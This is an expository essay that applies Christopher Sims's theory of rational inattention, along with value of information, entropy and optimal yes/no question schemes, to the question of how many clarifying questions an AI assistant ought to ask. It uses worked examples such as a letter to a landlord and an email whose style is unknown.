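# Rational inattention and the number of clarifying questions an AI assistant should ask

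## Clarifying questions and what they trade off

People who ask an AI assistant to write or plan something usually leave out some of their requirements. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July". This request specifies the country, length and month, but not the budget, whether the traveller prefers museums or restaurants, or whether children are coming. The paper calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent responses remain possible.

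An assistant that receives such a request can guess the missing details and produce an itinerary straight away, or it can ask the user about them first. If it guesses wrong, the user may not be able to use the plan. But the user has to read each question, work out an answer and type it, and answering ten questions may take more effort than the plan is worth. The assistant therefore has to weigh the value of more information against the effort of getting it. Economists study this kind of problem using rational inattention, Christopher Sims's theory of how much an agent should learn before acting when learning takes effort.

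Requests often leave out relevant information, at least in research work. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a system that searches the literature and writes long reports. They found 203 cases in which a researcher reworded the opening query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final query added information, most often about scope, such as the period or population of interest. Presumably the researchers reworded these queries because the first answer fell short, so the share of all requests that leave out such information is likely to be lower.

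### What counts as a clarifying question

A clarifying question is one the assistant asks about what the user wants before it produces the output. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Is That Clear?*. Participants in their experiment had to choose a smart lock and get it installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. Either option could meet the deadline, and only the user could choose between them.

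This is narrower than the definition in *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), an early machine-learning paper on the subject, which takes in any question that asks for information missing from the given context. Three kinds of question fall outside the narrower sense:

- A request for permission comes when the assistant already has a course of action and needs a go-ahead. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate apps, keeps the two apart. A user who wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" and has bought several must say which one. A user who has told the assistant to check back if a price rises only has to approve the purchase or refuse it.
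- A follow-up offer, such as an offer to list hotels once the itinerary is done, comes after the output. The user can ignore it and still have the plan.
- A test of the user's knowledge is what a teacher poses in class, already knowing the answer. Zheng and colleagues likewise set aside questions that prompt users to reason about an answer they have received.

Researchers differ on what counts as a clarifying question. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, label clarifications, confirmations and suggestions separately, but count them all against one budget of interruptions unless a policy requires the exchange. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts requests for approval and permission as clarification but leaves out optional follow-ups. This is one reason figures on how often assistants ask questions are hard to compare.

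Those figures vary widely. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten language models, none newer than the GPT-4.1 generation, on ambiguous factual questions. Most could recognise the ambiguity when told to look for it, but even the model that asked most often did so only about 5% of the time. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two human annotators would have asked about at least 96% of a sample of vague queries, compared with about 2% for the more recent Qwen3.5-27B without special prompting. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports higher rates for tasks that withheld information, with assistants consulting the user in 47.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 96.2% (OpenAI's Astra) of them.

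An assistant can also ask many questions without asking useful ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) covers assistants that operate a computer for simulated users. Of the 609 questions the assistants asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about one the user had already stated.

### Belief, utility and information

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the assistant expects to learn and what it would do differently afterwards. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan) describes a user who wants help with an email. Such emails tend to be either long and polite or short and direct. Users may not respond well to a blunt question about politeness, but they may be willing to say whether the email should open with a salutation.

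Suppose 70 of every 100 people who make this request want a long email. Before asking anything, the assistant should put the probability of "long" at 0.7, which is its **prior belief**. Suppose also that 90% of the people who want a long email would say yes to a salutation, and 20% of those who want a short one would too. Out of 100 users, 63 who want a long email and 6 who want a short one would say yes, so a yes raises the probability of "long" to 63/69, or 0.91. Of the 31 who would say no, 7 want a long email, so a no lowers the probability to 7/31, or 0.23. The revised probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, is the **posterior belief**.

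Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the user. In this example, an email in the right style is worth 6, and one in the wrong style is worth 2 because the user can still fix it. The **expected utility** of an output is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Under the prior, the long email has an expected utility of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, and the short one has 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2. The long email is therefore the default output, the one the assistant produces if it learns nothing more.

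The **value of information** of a question is the expected gain in the value of the final decision from learning the answer, before anyone subtracts the cost of getting it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for AI agents as

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the current belief and V(b) is the expected utility of the best output under that belief. The sum runs over the possible answers y to question q, p(y) is the probability of each answer, and b_y is the posterior after that answer. For the email, V(b) is 4.8. A yes has probability 0.69 and makes the long email worth 5.65. A no has probability 0.31 and makes the short email the better choice, worth 5.10. The weighted average is 5.48, so the question is worth 5.48 − 4.8 = 0.68.

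All of that 0.68 comes from the cases where the user answers no. After a yes, the assistant writes the same email it would have written without asking, and an answer that cannot change the output has no value.

**Entropy** measures uncertainty without regard to what is at stake. For possibilities with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, and its unit is the **bit**. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The email's 70/30 split has 0.88 bits, and the salutation question reduces this to 0.53 on average.

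A question can reduce entropy without having any value. If the user planned to rewrite the draft anyway and valued either style at 4, the salutation question would still remove 0.35 bits but would be worth nothing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to assistants that choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove, since they may rate a question highly even when the answer has no bearing on the task.

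### Two open details

Suppose a user types "Write to my landlord about the lease" without saying whether they want to renew or whether the letter should also speak for a flatmate. The assistant has no evidence on either detail, so each of the four combinations has a prior probability of 1/4. A letter that gets both details right is worth 10 to the user, and any other letter is worth 0 because the user cannot send it.

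If the assistant writes without asking anything, any letter it picks has a one in four chance of being right, so its expected utility is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. If it first asks about renewal and the user answers truthfully, two combinations remain, so the chance of success is one half and the expected utility is 5. If it then asks about the flatmate and again gets a truthful answer, only one combination remains and the expected utility is 10.

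| Answers received | Combinations left | Entropy | Chance that both details are right | Expected utility before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 10 |

Each answer removes exactly one bit of uncertainty, but the first adds 2.5 to the letter's expected value and the second adds 5. They differ because the payoff is all-or-nothing, and after one answer the assistant still has only a 50% chance of getting the whole letter right. If the letter were instead worth 5 for each correct detail, its expected value would be 5 with no answers, 7.5 with one and 10 with two, so each question would add 2.5.

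The table assumes that users know the answers and give them correctly, but they do not always. In another of Park and colleagues' examples, a visitor planning a trip to an unfamiliar city cannot tell beforehand what kind of tourist she will be there. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with such answers scored about half as well as the others. In one typical failure, the assistant asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, but the website held data for 2024, and all four runs failed.

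### Why no fixed number fits every request

The easiest policy to build is to ask a set number of questions before every output. Dong and colleagues object that this ignores what the particular task needs, and the landlord letter supports their objection. Suppose each answer the user has to give subtracts 1 from the value they get. Two questions then subtract 2 and add 7.5, so they are worth asking, but small changes to the request would make them no longer worth asking.

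The first change lowers the stakes, so that a correct letter is worth 1 instead of 10. The two answers then add 0.75, but asking for them still subtracts 2. Dong and colleagues used a similar contrast in their tests, where a correct guess at an animal earned 1 and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10.

If the stakes return to their original level but earlier conversations make the assistant 95% sure of each detail independently, its default letter is right about 90% of the time and worth about 9. Perfect answers could then add at most 1, which is again less than the 2 lost by asking.

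The number of gaps matters too. With eight open details of the same all-or-nothing kind, two answers leave one chance in 64 of a correct letter. Answering lowers the user's utility by 2, while the output has an expected utility of 0.16. Requests vary this much in at least one test, the research task that Zhang and colleagues use, where the simulated user holds between 2 and 20 hidden clues and reveals one per question. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask about details missing from image requests. They randomized the number of missing details in each request so that the assistant would not come to rely on a fixed number of questions.

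A question's value also depends on the user's purpose. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. For most purposes the wood hardly matters, but if the picture will advertise a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food. Some questions are not worth asking however high the stakes, because the assistant can find the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a price that appears on the product page.

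### The assistant learns, the user pays

Deciding request by request raises a difficulty that does not arise in the economic theory, where the person who gains the information also spends the time or money to get it. A shopper who compares prices spends their own time, gains the knowledge and lives with the purchase. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) states the standard definition in these terms: the value of perfect information is the most that a decision maker would pay to have it before acting. This value is never negative, and the cost of the information is subtracted separately. A decision maker who buys too much information bears the loss and so has good reason to stop.

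A clarifying question splits these roles between the assistant and the user. The assistant chooses the question, receives the answer and decides what to produce. The user reads the question, thinks about it, types an answer and gets whatever output results. The assistant has no stake in the user's effort unless its designers give it one.

Some existing proposals do assign a cost to the user's time and effort. Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed cost for each question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues go further and assume that the assistant shares the user's reward function, including the cost of reading questions and writing answers, and knows those costs. That assumption makes the split harmless, but it is a strong one, as Zhang and colleagues note that the amount of task success a user would give up to avoid effort varies from person to person and is unknown in advance. OpenAI sensibly tells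 its assistants that trivial questions may waste the user's time, in a rule reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), but it doesn't quantify that time.

An assistant that underestimates the effort of answering can ask questions that leave the user worse off. Suppose each answer about the landlord letter takes the user 4 units of effort, perhaps because the user is on a phone and has to check with the flatmate. Asking both questions yields a perfect letter, worth 10, for 8 units of effort, a net gain of 2. Writing at once yields 2.5 on average and takes no effort from the user, so the user is better off with the guess. An assistant that puts the effort at 3 per answer expects a net gain of 4 from asking, so it asks both questions. An assistant that considers only the quality of the letter also asks both.

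## Sims's model of rational inattention

In Christopher Sims's theory, a single agent chooses what to learn, uses its own attention to learn it, and bears the consequences of the resulting decision. Sims (1942–2026) was a macroeconomist who wanted to know why prices and household spending respond so slowly to economic news. Other economists had attributed the delay to the cost of changing prices, other adjustment costs, or news that arrives late. In *Rational inattention*, Sims (2005) objected that these explanations match the data only with elaborate extra assumptions that are hard to connect to observation. He also pointed out that most people come across far more relevant information every day than they act on.

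Sims set out the idea in a 1998 paper and developed it in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003). The later paper treats the agent as a communication channel with limited capacity, like an internet connection that carries only so many bits per second. The agent reacts to news gradually and with errors, even if changing course costs nothing. In a formal model, the capacity limit can therefore play much the same role as an adjustment cost.

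Earlier models of costly learning usually fixed the form that information could take. In one common type, an investor either pays a set price and learns everything about an asset or pays nothing and learns nothing. Sims let the agent choose any signal, meaning any piece of evidence, accurate or not, that depends on the unknown facts. As he put it, "the nature, not just the quantity" of the agent's uncertainty is open to choice. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) give the example of a bank balance in their review of the field, *Rational Inattention*. Someone who pays high fees for an overdraft may want to know a negative balance precisely and a positive one only roughly.

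### The agent's problem

Call the unknown state of the world x and the agent's prior belief about it g(x). The agent chooses a signal, sees what it shows, updates the prior by Bayes' rule and takes the action y with the highest expected utility. If two different signals led to the same action, the agent would be paying to tell them apart for no benefit. An optimal plan therefore has one signal for each action the agent might take, and a single function describes the whole plan: f(y, x), the probability that the state is x and the agent does y. The agent chooses f to

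maximise Σ f(y, x) · U(y, x) − λ · I(y; x)

subject to Σ_y f(y, x) = g(x) for every x

The first term is expected utility. I(y; x) is the **mutual information** between action and state, which is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior. λ is the utility the agent gives up per unit of information. The constraint keeps beliefs consistent with the prior. If 70% of people want a long email, the probability the agent assigns to a person wanting one must still average 70% across the signals it might receive.

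In rational inattention models, economists usually calculate entropy with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, or about 1.44 bits. In the formulas below, λ is a price per nat.

### Choosing between a few options

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved this problem for an agent who must pick one option from a list. If the options' true payoffs are v₁, v₂ and so on, the agent picks option i with probability

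P(i | v) = p_i · e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j p_j · e^(v_j/λ)

Here p_i is the probability of picking option i, averaged over the possible states. The agent makes mistakes because removing all its uncertainty isn't worth the attention, but it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. As λ approaches zero, it almost always picks the best option. If the options look identical beforehand, the p_i terms cancel, leaving the multinomial logit formula, which economists had long used to describe consumers' choices.

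If one option looks better beforehand, its p_i is larger, which tilts the choice towards it whatever the true payoffs are. In the email example from the previous section, the probability that the user wanted a long email was 0.7, and the payoff was 6 for the right style and 2 for the wrong one. Suppose the agent can now choose any signal about the style, with λ = 2. Under the solution, it writes a long email about 76% of the time. It gets the style right 96% of the time when the user wants a long email, but only 70% of the time when the user wants a short one. With a 50/50 prior, it would be right 88% of the time in both cases.

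In this example, the agent also benefits from being free to choose any signal. Finding out the style for certain would raise expected utility by 1.2, from 4.8 to 6, but the attention required would reduce it by 1.22. An agent who could only learn everything or nothing would therefore learn nothing. The optimal signal is sometimes wrong, but it adds 0.72 and the attention it requires subtracts only 0.49, so the agent does better by using it.

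Maćkowiak and colleagues apply the formula to hiring. An employer who expects applicants from one group to be good chooses signals that favour them, so a member of that group is more likely to get the job than an equally good applicant from another group. The employer's limited attention thus adds to any advantage the group gets from its reputation.

Because the model accounts for the prior, it also avoids a well-known oddity of the ordinary logit formula. Suppose a traveller takes a train half the time and a bus half the time, and then a second bus becomes available that differs only in colour. The ordinary formula gives each of the three a probability of one third, so the train's probability falls from one half to one third. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive traveller who knows the buses are equivalent has no reason to tell them apart and still takes the train half the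 time.

### Choosing a number

Many decisions concern an amount, such as a price. Suppose a manager sets a price y when the best price is ax, where x is an unknown change in costs and a measures how strongly the best price depends on it. The firm loses r(ax − y)² when the manager misses the best price, so r measures the stakes. The prior for x is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². With a quadratic loss and a normal prior, the optimal signal is x plus normally distributed noise, and the manager only has to decide how much noise to accept.

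Define attention, ξ, as the share of the prior variance that the signal removes. The expected loss is then ra²σ²(1 − ξ), and the information costs (λ/2) · ln(1/(1 − ξ)). A little more attention reduces the loss at the rate ra²σ² and raises the cost at the rate λ/(2(1 − ξ)). The two rates are equal when ξ = 1 − λ/(2ra²σ²). Attention cannot be negative, so the full solution is

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2ra²σ²))

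With r = a = 1 and σ² = 4, a manager who learns nothing loses 4 on average. The table gives the solution and the net gain over learning nothing at four prices of information.

| λ | Attention | Variance left | Information bought | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.5 bits | 2.46 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 bit | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 bits | 0.61 |
| 8 or more | 0 | 4 | none | 0 |

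At λ = 2, the manager raises the price by only 0.75, on average, when the best price rises by 1. This is the sluggishness Sims set out to explain. It varies between shocks because the manager attends more closely where the stakes or the uncertainty are greater. If a second product's best price moves half as much with costs (a = 0.5), a fully informed manager would move its price half as far as the first product's. At λ = 2, the inattentive manager ignores the second product and never changes its price.

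Maćkowiak and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a firm's prices might respond quickly to conditions in its own market and slowly to the economy as a whole. Conditions in its own market vary more, so the firm watches them more closely. When conditions change over time, limited attention also delays the response, so the largest price change comes some time after the shock.

### When learning nothing is best

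The last row of the table follows from the rates at zero attention, where a little attention reduces the loss at the rate 4 and raises the cost at the rate λ/2. When λ is 8 or more, even the smallest signal raises the cost by at least as much as it reduces the loss. The manager then rationally keeps the price that looked best beforehand, even though the information would have improved the decision.

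The email has a similar limit. Above a price of about 4.7, the agent gets no signal and always writes the long version, because a weak signal would not change its mind and a signal strong enough to do so costs too much. If the two styles were equally likely, some learning would be worthwhile at any finite price. Even a slight hint would then decide which email to write, and it would cost almost nothing because moving a belief slightly away from 50/50 removes almost no entropy. In this example, then, learning nothing is optimal only if the agent already leans far enough towards one answer for the price it faces.

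### Fixed capacity and the shadow price

In his 2003 paper, Sims gave the agent a fixed capacity κ instead of subtracting λ from its utility for each unit of information. The agent can use information without losing utility as long as I(y; x) ≤ κ, but cannot exceed that limit. For any single decision, the two versions have the same solution. In the capacity version, λ is the **shadow price** of capacity, meaning the utility the agent would gain per unit from a small increase in capacity. With the numbers used above and a capacity of one bit, a manager would choose attention of 0.75, and the shadow price would be 2.

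The versions make different predictions when the decision changes. If the stakes double to r = 2, a manager with λ fixed at 2 processes 1.5 bits and raises attention to 0.875. A manager with a fixed capacity of one bit still has attention of 0.75, and only the shadow price changes, from 2 to 4. An agent with a fixed capacity and only one thing to learn about also never chooses to learn nothing, because spare capacity has no other use.

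Sims thought of a person as dividing their capacity among all the uncertainties they face, with λ as the shadow price of capacity in that overall problem. One small decision would then barely affect λ, which is a good reason to treat it as given. Most later work treats λ as constant. Maćkowiak and colleagues find it more realistic to let agents choose the total amount of information, but concede that fatigue may raise λ as agents process more.

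### Can the agent choose any signal?

Maćkowiak and colleagues reduce the theory to three assumptions: information is available in any form the agent likes, the agent chooses optimally which information to get, and the cost of that information is proportional to mutual information. They regard the first two as the main ones and are willing to replace the third.

The first assumption clearly fails in some cases. A prospector who wants to know whether there is oil under a field has to drill a test well. There is no cheaper, vaguer signal to buy, and the main expense is the drilling. Sims made a similar point about the head of a drug company who might order a clinical trial, ask a focus group to choose between two packages, or step outside to see if it is raining. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, each of these yields one bit, yet their costs are unrelated. Sims concluded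 that bits are a poor measure of cost when someone has to produce the information. He meant his theory for information that is freely available but takes effort to absorb.

In their review, Maćkowiak and colleagues accept this limit and answer that modellers can add a constraint listing the available signals. Some already do so, for example by requiring a firm to learn about its own market and the wider economy separately. But the more such constraints a model needs, the closer it comes to the older theories that Sims wanted to improve on. Maćkowiak and colleagues also argue that the older assumptions can be just as extreme. In one classic model of shopping, buyers can only discover prices one shop at a time, so every shop charges the monopoly price. That result no longer holds if buyers can compare several shops at once, even imperfectly.

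### Do people choose information optimally?

The theory only requires people with limited attention to behave as if they had solved a hard optimisation problem about how to use it. Even this may seem odd, but Maćkowiak and colleagues argue in their review that it is plausible for decisions people repeat. A personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day, for example, learns where to look. They do not expect the theory to fit new and hurried decisions as well, such as what to look at when the car in front bursts a tyre.

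Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test of whether people's choices are consistent with optimal learning under some cost of information. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, applied similar tests to students in New York. On each trial, the students saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They knew the odds beforehand and had no time limit, so they could always be right if they counted the balls. Few of them were always right, and their mistakes show how much effort they thought the money was worth.

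Dean and Neligh tested whether people adjust their attention at all. They showed 28 subjects screens with either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Subjects earned points, which were chances of winning a cash prize. In one block of trials, they chose between a safe option worth 50 points and an option b worth slightly more than 50 with 51 red balls and clearly less with 49. With so little to gain from b, looking closely was hardly worthwhile, and subjects chose b only 28% of the time when there were 51 red balls. In the other block, they could also choose a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. Dean and Neligh randomised the order of the blocks. The third option gave subjects a reason to find out which screen they faced, and they chose b 56% of the time when there were 51 red balls. If people received a fixed amount of information whatever the options,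 adding an option could never make them choose an existing one more often.

In a second experiment, the average accuracy of 52 subjects rose from 67% to 75% as the reward for a correct answer rose from 5 points to 95. This counts against a fixed capacity, under which accuracy should have stayed the same. For 81% of subjects, Dean and Neligh found no significant departure from optimal learning under some cost of information. They acknowledge that this test is easy to pass, since it requires only that subjects pick each option more often when it is correct and do not become less accurate as the reward grows.

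The prediction that people will sometimes learn nothing did less well. In a third experiment, 54 subjects earned $10 for a correct answer, and Dean and Neligh varied how likely one of the two answers was beforehand. Suppose someone's choices at 50/50 odds show that they look until they are about 70% sure. If they are then told that one answer is 75% likely, Sims's model predicts that they will give that answer every time without looking, because they are already more than 70% sure. Depending on the odds, between 27% and 35% of the subjects in this position always gave the more likely answer, compared with between 0% and 13% of those who still had reason to look. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most subjects who should not have looked still chose the less likely answer at least some of the time. Some of them may have found particular screens easy to read, so these figures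 probably understate how well the prediction holds.

### Is mutual information the right cost?

The entropy cost is a reasonable choice because information theorists have shown that mutual information is proportional to the average number of symbols, or yes/no questions, needed to convey a message in the most efficient code. It is also convenient because the total cost is the same whether a fact is learned in stages or all at once. Maćkowiak and colleagues compare it to the standard production functions of economics, which are tractable and roughly right but not universally valid.

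Dean and Neligh's results go against Sims's model in two ways. First, their subjects responded too weakly to rewards. By the logit formula, 67% accuracy for a reward of 5 points implies a price of information of about 7 points per nat. At that price, a subject playing for 95 points should almost never be wrong, but average accuracy was 75%, which implies a price of about 86 points per nat. Averaging over people with very different costs could explain part of the gap, so Dean and Neligh also compared each subject's accuracy at different rewards. Of 221 such comparisons, 66 showed a response significantly weaker than the entropy cost allows and 8 showed one significantly stronger.

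The second problem is that an entropy cost ignores how similar states are. In a fourth experiment, 23 subjects had to judge whether the number of red balls on a screen was above or below a cut-off near 50. The number ranged from 47 to 54 in one version and from 41 to 60 in the widest. The payoff depended only on the side of the cut-off, so under an entropy cost subjects should have made as many mistakes with 60 red balls as with 51. Instead, each extra ball away from 50 raised the chance of a correct answer by about three percentage points. Hébert and Woodford's proposed cost function, which makes neighbouring states harder to tell apart, fits these results much better.

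The review replies that a screen full of balls does not offer the signal an efficient learner would choose. Subjects have to count or estimate, which is harder when the numbers are close. If they could ask someone who knew which colour was more common, 51 against 49 would be as easy as 90 against 10, and entropy would be a more reasonable measure. This is a good answer to the fourth experiment, and it suggests that entropy may be a better measure for an assistant that can ask its user directly than it was for these students.

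It does less to explain the weak response to rewards, because every trial in that experiment used 49 or 51 red balls, so the similarity of the states never changed. Dean and Neligh fitted those results far better by raising mutual information to a power of about 4, which gives each further unit of information a much higher cost than the last. Yet for the fourth experiment alone the best power was 0.94, close to the power of 1 that makes cost proportional to information. The right cost curve seems to depend on the task, and a value of λ estimated from one decision may be badly wrong for another with higher stakes.

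## From bits of information to a number of questions

In Sims's model, each unit of information lowers an agent's payoff by λ, whatever form it comes in. Clarifying questions differ because answering one lowers the user's payoff by a fixed amount c, however much the answer reveals. If every answer provided exactly one bit, λ and c would be equivalent, and economists' results about λ would apply directly to clarifying questions. Matějka and McKay give a reason to think this is roughly true. They show that if someone learns only by asking yes/no questions, and each question lowers their payoff by the same amount, the expected reduction in entropy is proportional to the number of questions they expect to ask.

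### The fewest yes/no questions

The argument relies on the result about efficient codes from the previous section. Suppose a user asks for a birthday message without saying who it is for. Based on earlier requests, the assistant estimates a probability of 1/2 that it is for a friend, 1/4 that it is for a parent, and 1/8 each that it is for a colleague or a neighbour. These probabilities have an entropy of 1.75 bits. The assistant can ask whether the message is for a friend, then a parent, then a colleague, stopping once it knows the recipient. It needs one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three the rest of the time, which averages 1.75 questions.

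Huffman's algorithm finds the best scheme for any set of probabilities. It merges the two least likely possibilities into a group, adds their probabilities, and repeats this until only one group remains. Undoing the merges in reverse order gives the questions. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, state how well the best scheme does:

H ≤ average number of questions < H + 1

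Here H is the entropy in bits. The average number of questions can't be lower than H because a yes/no answer removes at most one bit of uncertainty on average. This average equals H only if every probability is a power of one half, as in the birthday example, because each question can then split the remaining probability evenly.

The gap is always less than one question, but it can be large compared with H. If the assistant is 90% sure that a tenant wants to renew a lease, the entropy is 0.47 bits, yet finding out for certain takes one question. With two independent details, each 90% certain, the assistant can first ask whether both guesses are right. The answer is yes 81% of the time, and the best scheme takes 1.29 questions on average, or about 0.65 per detail. Combining more details brings the average per detail down towards the entropy. This is why Maćkowiak and colleagues describe entropy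 as a bound that can be reached when someone processes information repeatedly, but a user with one letter to write doesn't provide that repetition.

### Questions a person can answer

Huffman's algorithm puts no limit on how complicated a question can be. To choose between 20 draft itineraries, an assistant might have to ask whether the user wants one of numbers 2, 3, 7, 11 and 18, and the user would have to read all five to reply. Dagan and colleagues show that an assistant can need a stock of about 1.25ⁿ different questions to match the algorithm exactly, whatever the probabilities of the n possibilities. *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions* (Filmus and Mehalel, 2021) extends this result to questions with more than two answers, and the figure for three answers is about 1.38ⁿ.

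Simpler questions can come close when the possibilities have a natural order, such as dates or amounts. Asking only "is it less than this?" can guarantee an average of at most H + 2 questions. Dagan and colleagues reduce this limit to H + 1 by also allowing "is it exactly this?". Their method asks about the most likely possibility if its probability is above 0.3, and otherwise asks the comparison that comes closest to an even split. Suppose 98% of users want a two-page letter, 1% want one page and 1% want three. An assistant that can only ask "fewer than two?" and "more than two?" almost always needs both questions, while one that starts with "two pages?" needs an average of 1.02.

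Most requests leave several separate details open, and it is natural to ask about them one at a time. For r details, Dagan and colleagues can guarantee only that this approach takes at most H + r questions on average. Suppose a request has eight independent yes/no details and the assistant is 95% sure of each. The total entropy H is 2.3 bits, so the best scheme averages fewer than 3.3 questions, but settling the details one by one takes eight.

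People may also expect a final question that confirms the result, as in the parlour game, where the last question names a specific object and the answer is yes. Huffman's scheme stops as soon as only one possibility remains. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) proves that the average number of questions stays between H and H + 1 even if every game must end with this confirmation. For the landlord letter in the first section, where two yes/no details are open and all four combinations are equally likely, this requirement raises the average from 2 questions to 2.5.

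All these results count yes/no questions, but a question with four options can provide two bits, and one with eight can provide three. For example, an assistant can ask the tenant to choose between "renew, just me", "renew, both of us", "leave, just me" and "leave, both of us". If reading this longer question takes no more effort than reading a short one, the effort per bit is halved.

Finally, some of a request's entropy may not affect the output. If parents, colleagues and neighbours would all get the same formal birthday message, one question is enough, even though the recipient's identity has an entropy of 1.75 bits. Sims's agent never gathers information about such differences, but an assistant that asked one question for each bit missing from a prompt would ask too many.

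### The oil prospector

Even a well-designed question differs from the information in Sims's model, because nobody can get part of an answer. The prospector in the previous section, an example from Sims's *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics* (2010), has the same limitation. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that a model with a fixed price per observation fits the prospector's case better than rational inattention does.

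The two models predict different behaviour when the price changes. Suppose there is a 50% chance of oil, and developing the field gains 10 if there is oil and loses 10 if there isn't. Without a test, the prospector's expected gain is zero whether or not they develop the field. A test well raises it to 5, because the prospector then develops the field only if there is oil. The prospector therefore drills the test well and learns one bit if the price is below 5, and doesn't drill if it is higher.

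A rationally inattentive agent with the same payoffs gradually takes in less information as the price per bit rises. At 3 per bit, it takes in 0.56 bits and makes the right decision 91% of the time. At 6 per bit, it takes in 0.21 bits and is right 76% of the time. A prospector who had to pay 6 for a well would learn nothing.

Asking a user a question is closer to drilling, and Sims counted interviews and surveys as costly investigations. An assistant that searches a long conversation for clues about what the user wants is closer to the agent Sims had in mind. An assistant that asks questions has more freedom than the prospector because it can choose which question to ask and how to word it, but the user still has to answer the whole question.

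### The landlord letter at a price of 3

In the landlord example, a letter that gets both details right is worth 10 and any other letter is worth 0. Suppose first that each bit of information subtracts 3 from the letter's value, and then that each question does instead.

Sims's agent can choose any signal about the four combinations. At a price of 3 per bit, or 4.33 per nat, the logit formula gives the agent a 77% chance of writing the right letter, so the letter is worth 7.71 on average. The agent takes in 0.86 bits, which cost 2.58, leaving a net value of 5.13.

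An assistant that has to ask whole yes/no questions does worse. Guessing has a net value of 2.5. Asking only about renewal raises the letter's expected value to 5, but subtracting 3 for the question leaves 2. Asking about renewal first, and about the flatmate only if the tenant is renewing, takes 1.5 questions on average and yields the right letter 75% of the time, for a net value of 3. Asking both questions is the best plan, with a net value of 10 − 6 = 4.

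The agent's 5.13 is an upper bound on the net value of any plan made of yes/no questions at this price. Each truthful answer provides at most one bit on average, so buying the same information at 3 per bit would cost no more than asking the questions. Sims's agent could have bought exactly that information, and it chooses the best signal available, so its net value must be at least as high.

The bound can't be reached here because it assumes the agent can get a signal that points to the right combination 77% of the time and to each of the others about 8% of the time. Users who know what they want don't answer like that. If the agent could choose any one-bit signal, the best one would make the letter right 81% of the time. The answer about renewal is also worth one bit, but it makes the letter right only 50% of the time.

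How much this matters depends on the price:

| Price per bit or per question | Bits Sims's agent takes in | Its chance of a correct letter | Its net value | Best plan with yes/no questions | Net value of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 8.00 | Ask both | 8 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 91% | 6.26 | Ask both | 6 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 77% | 5.13 | Ask both | 4 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 65% | 4.46 | Guess | 2.5 |

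When the price of a question is low compared with the stakes, both approaches resolve nearly all the uncertainty, and a price per bit is a good substitute for a price per question. The substitute gets worse as the price rises. At a price of 4, the best plan in Sims's model still involves learning something, but the best plan with real questions is to ask none.

The bound also applies only to yes/no questions. If the four-option question above costs 3, it nets 7, well over 5.13. That question can deliver two bits, so the comparison should use a price of 1.5 per bit, and Sims's agent would net 7.06 at that price. To use the bound, a designer has to know the most information one question can deliver.

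### Learning one answer at a time

Sims's agent receives a single signal and then acts, while an assistant can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. Hébert and Woodford (2019) work out when this difference matters in *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*. Their agent gathers evidence gradually, choosing at each moment what to look at and whether to stop. As the time steps become very short, the agent chooses each option with the same probabilities as in a one-shot model.

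The match requires that the agent can freely choose its evidence at every step and has a reason to spread its learning over time. The one-shot cost of a signal must also equal the expected fall in some measure of the agent's uncertainty. Sims's model is a special case that uses entropy as the measure. An assistant can't choose its evidence freely, because it has only a short list of questions a user could answer. A single answer can take it from 50% to certainty, but the result still holds when beliefs sometimes change in large jumps.

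Another reason a fixed cost per question falls outside this family is that splitting a question into several can change the total cost. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (Zhong, 2020) shows that the family consists of the costs for which more informative signals never cost less and splitting a signal into stages leaves the expected total unchanged. With the landlord letter, the four-option question costs 3, but two yes/no questions that reveal the same thing cost 6.

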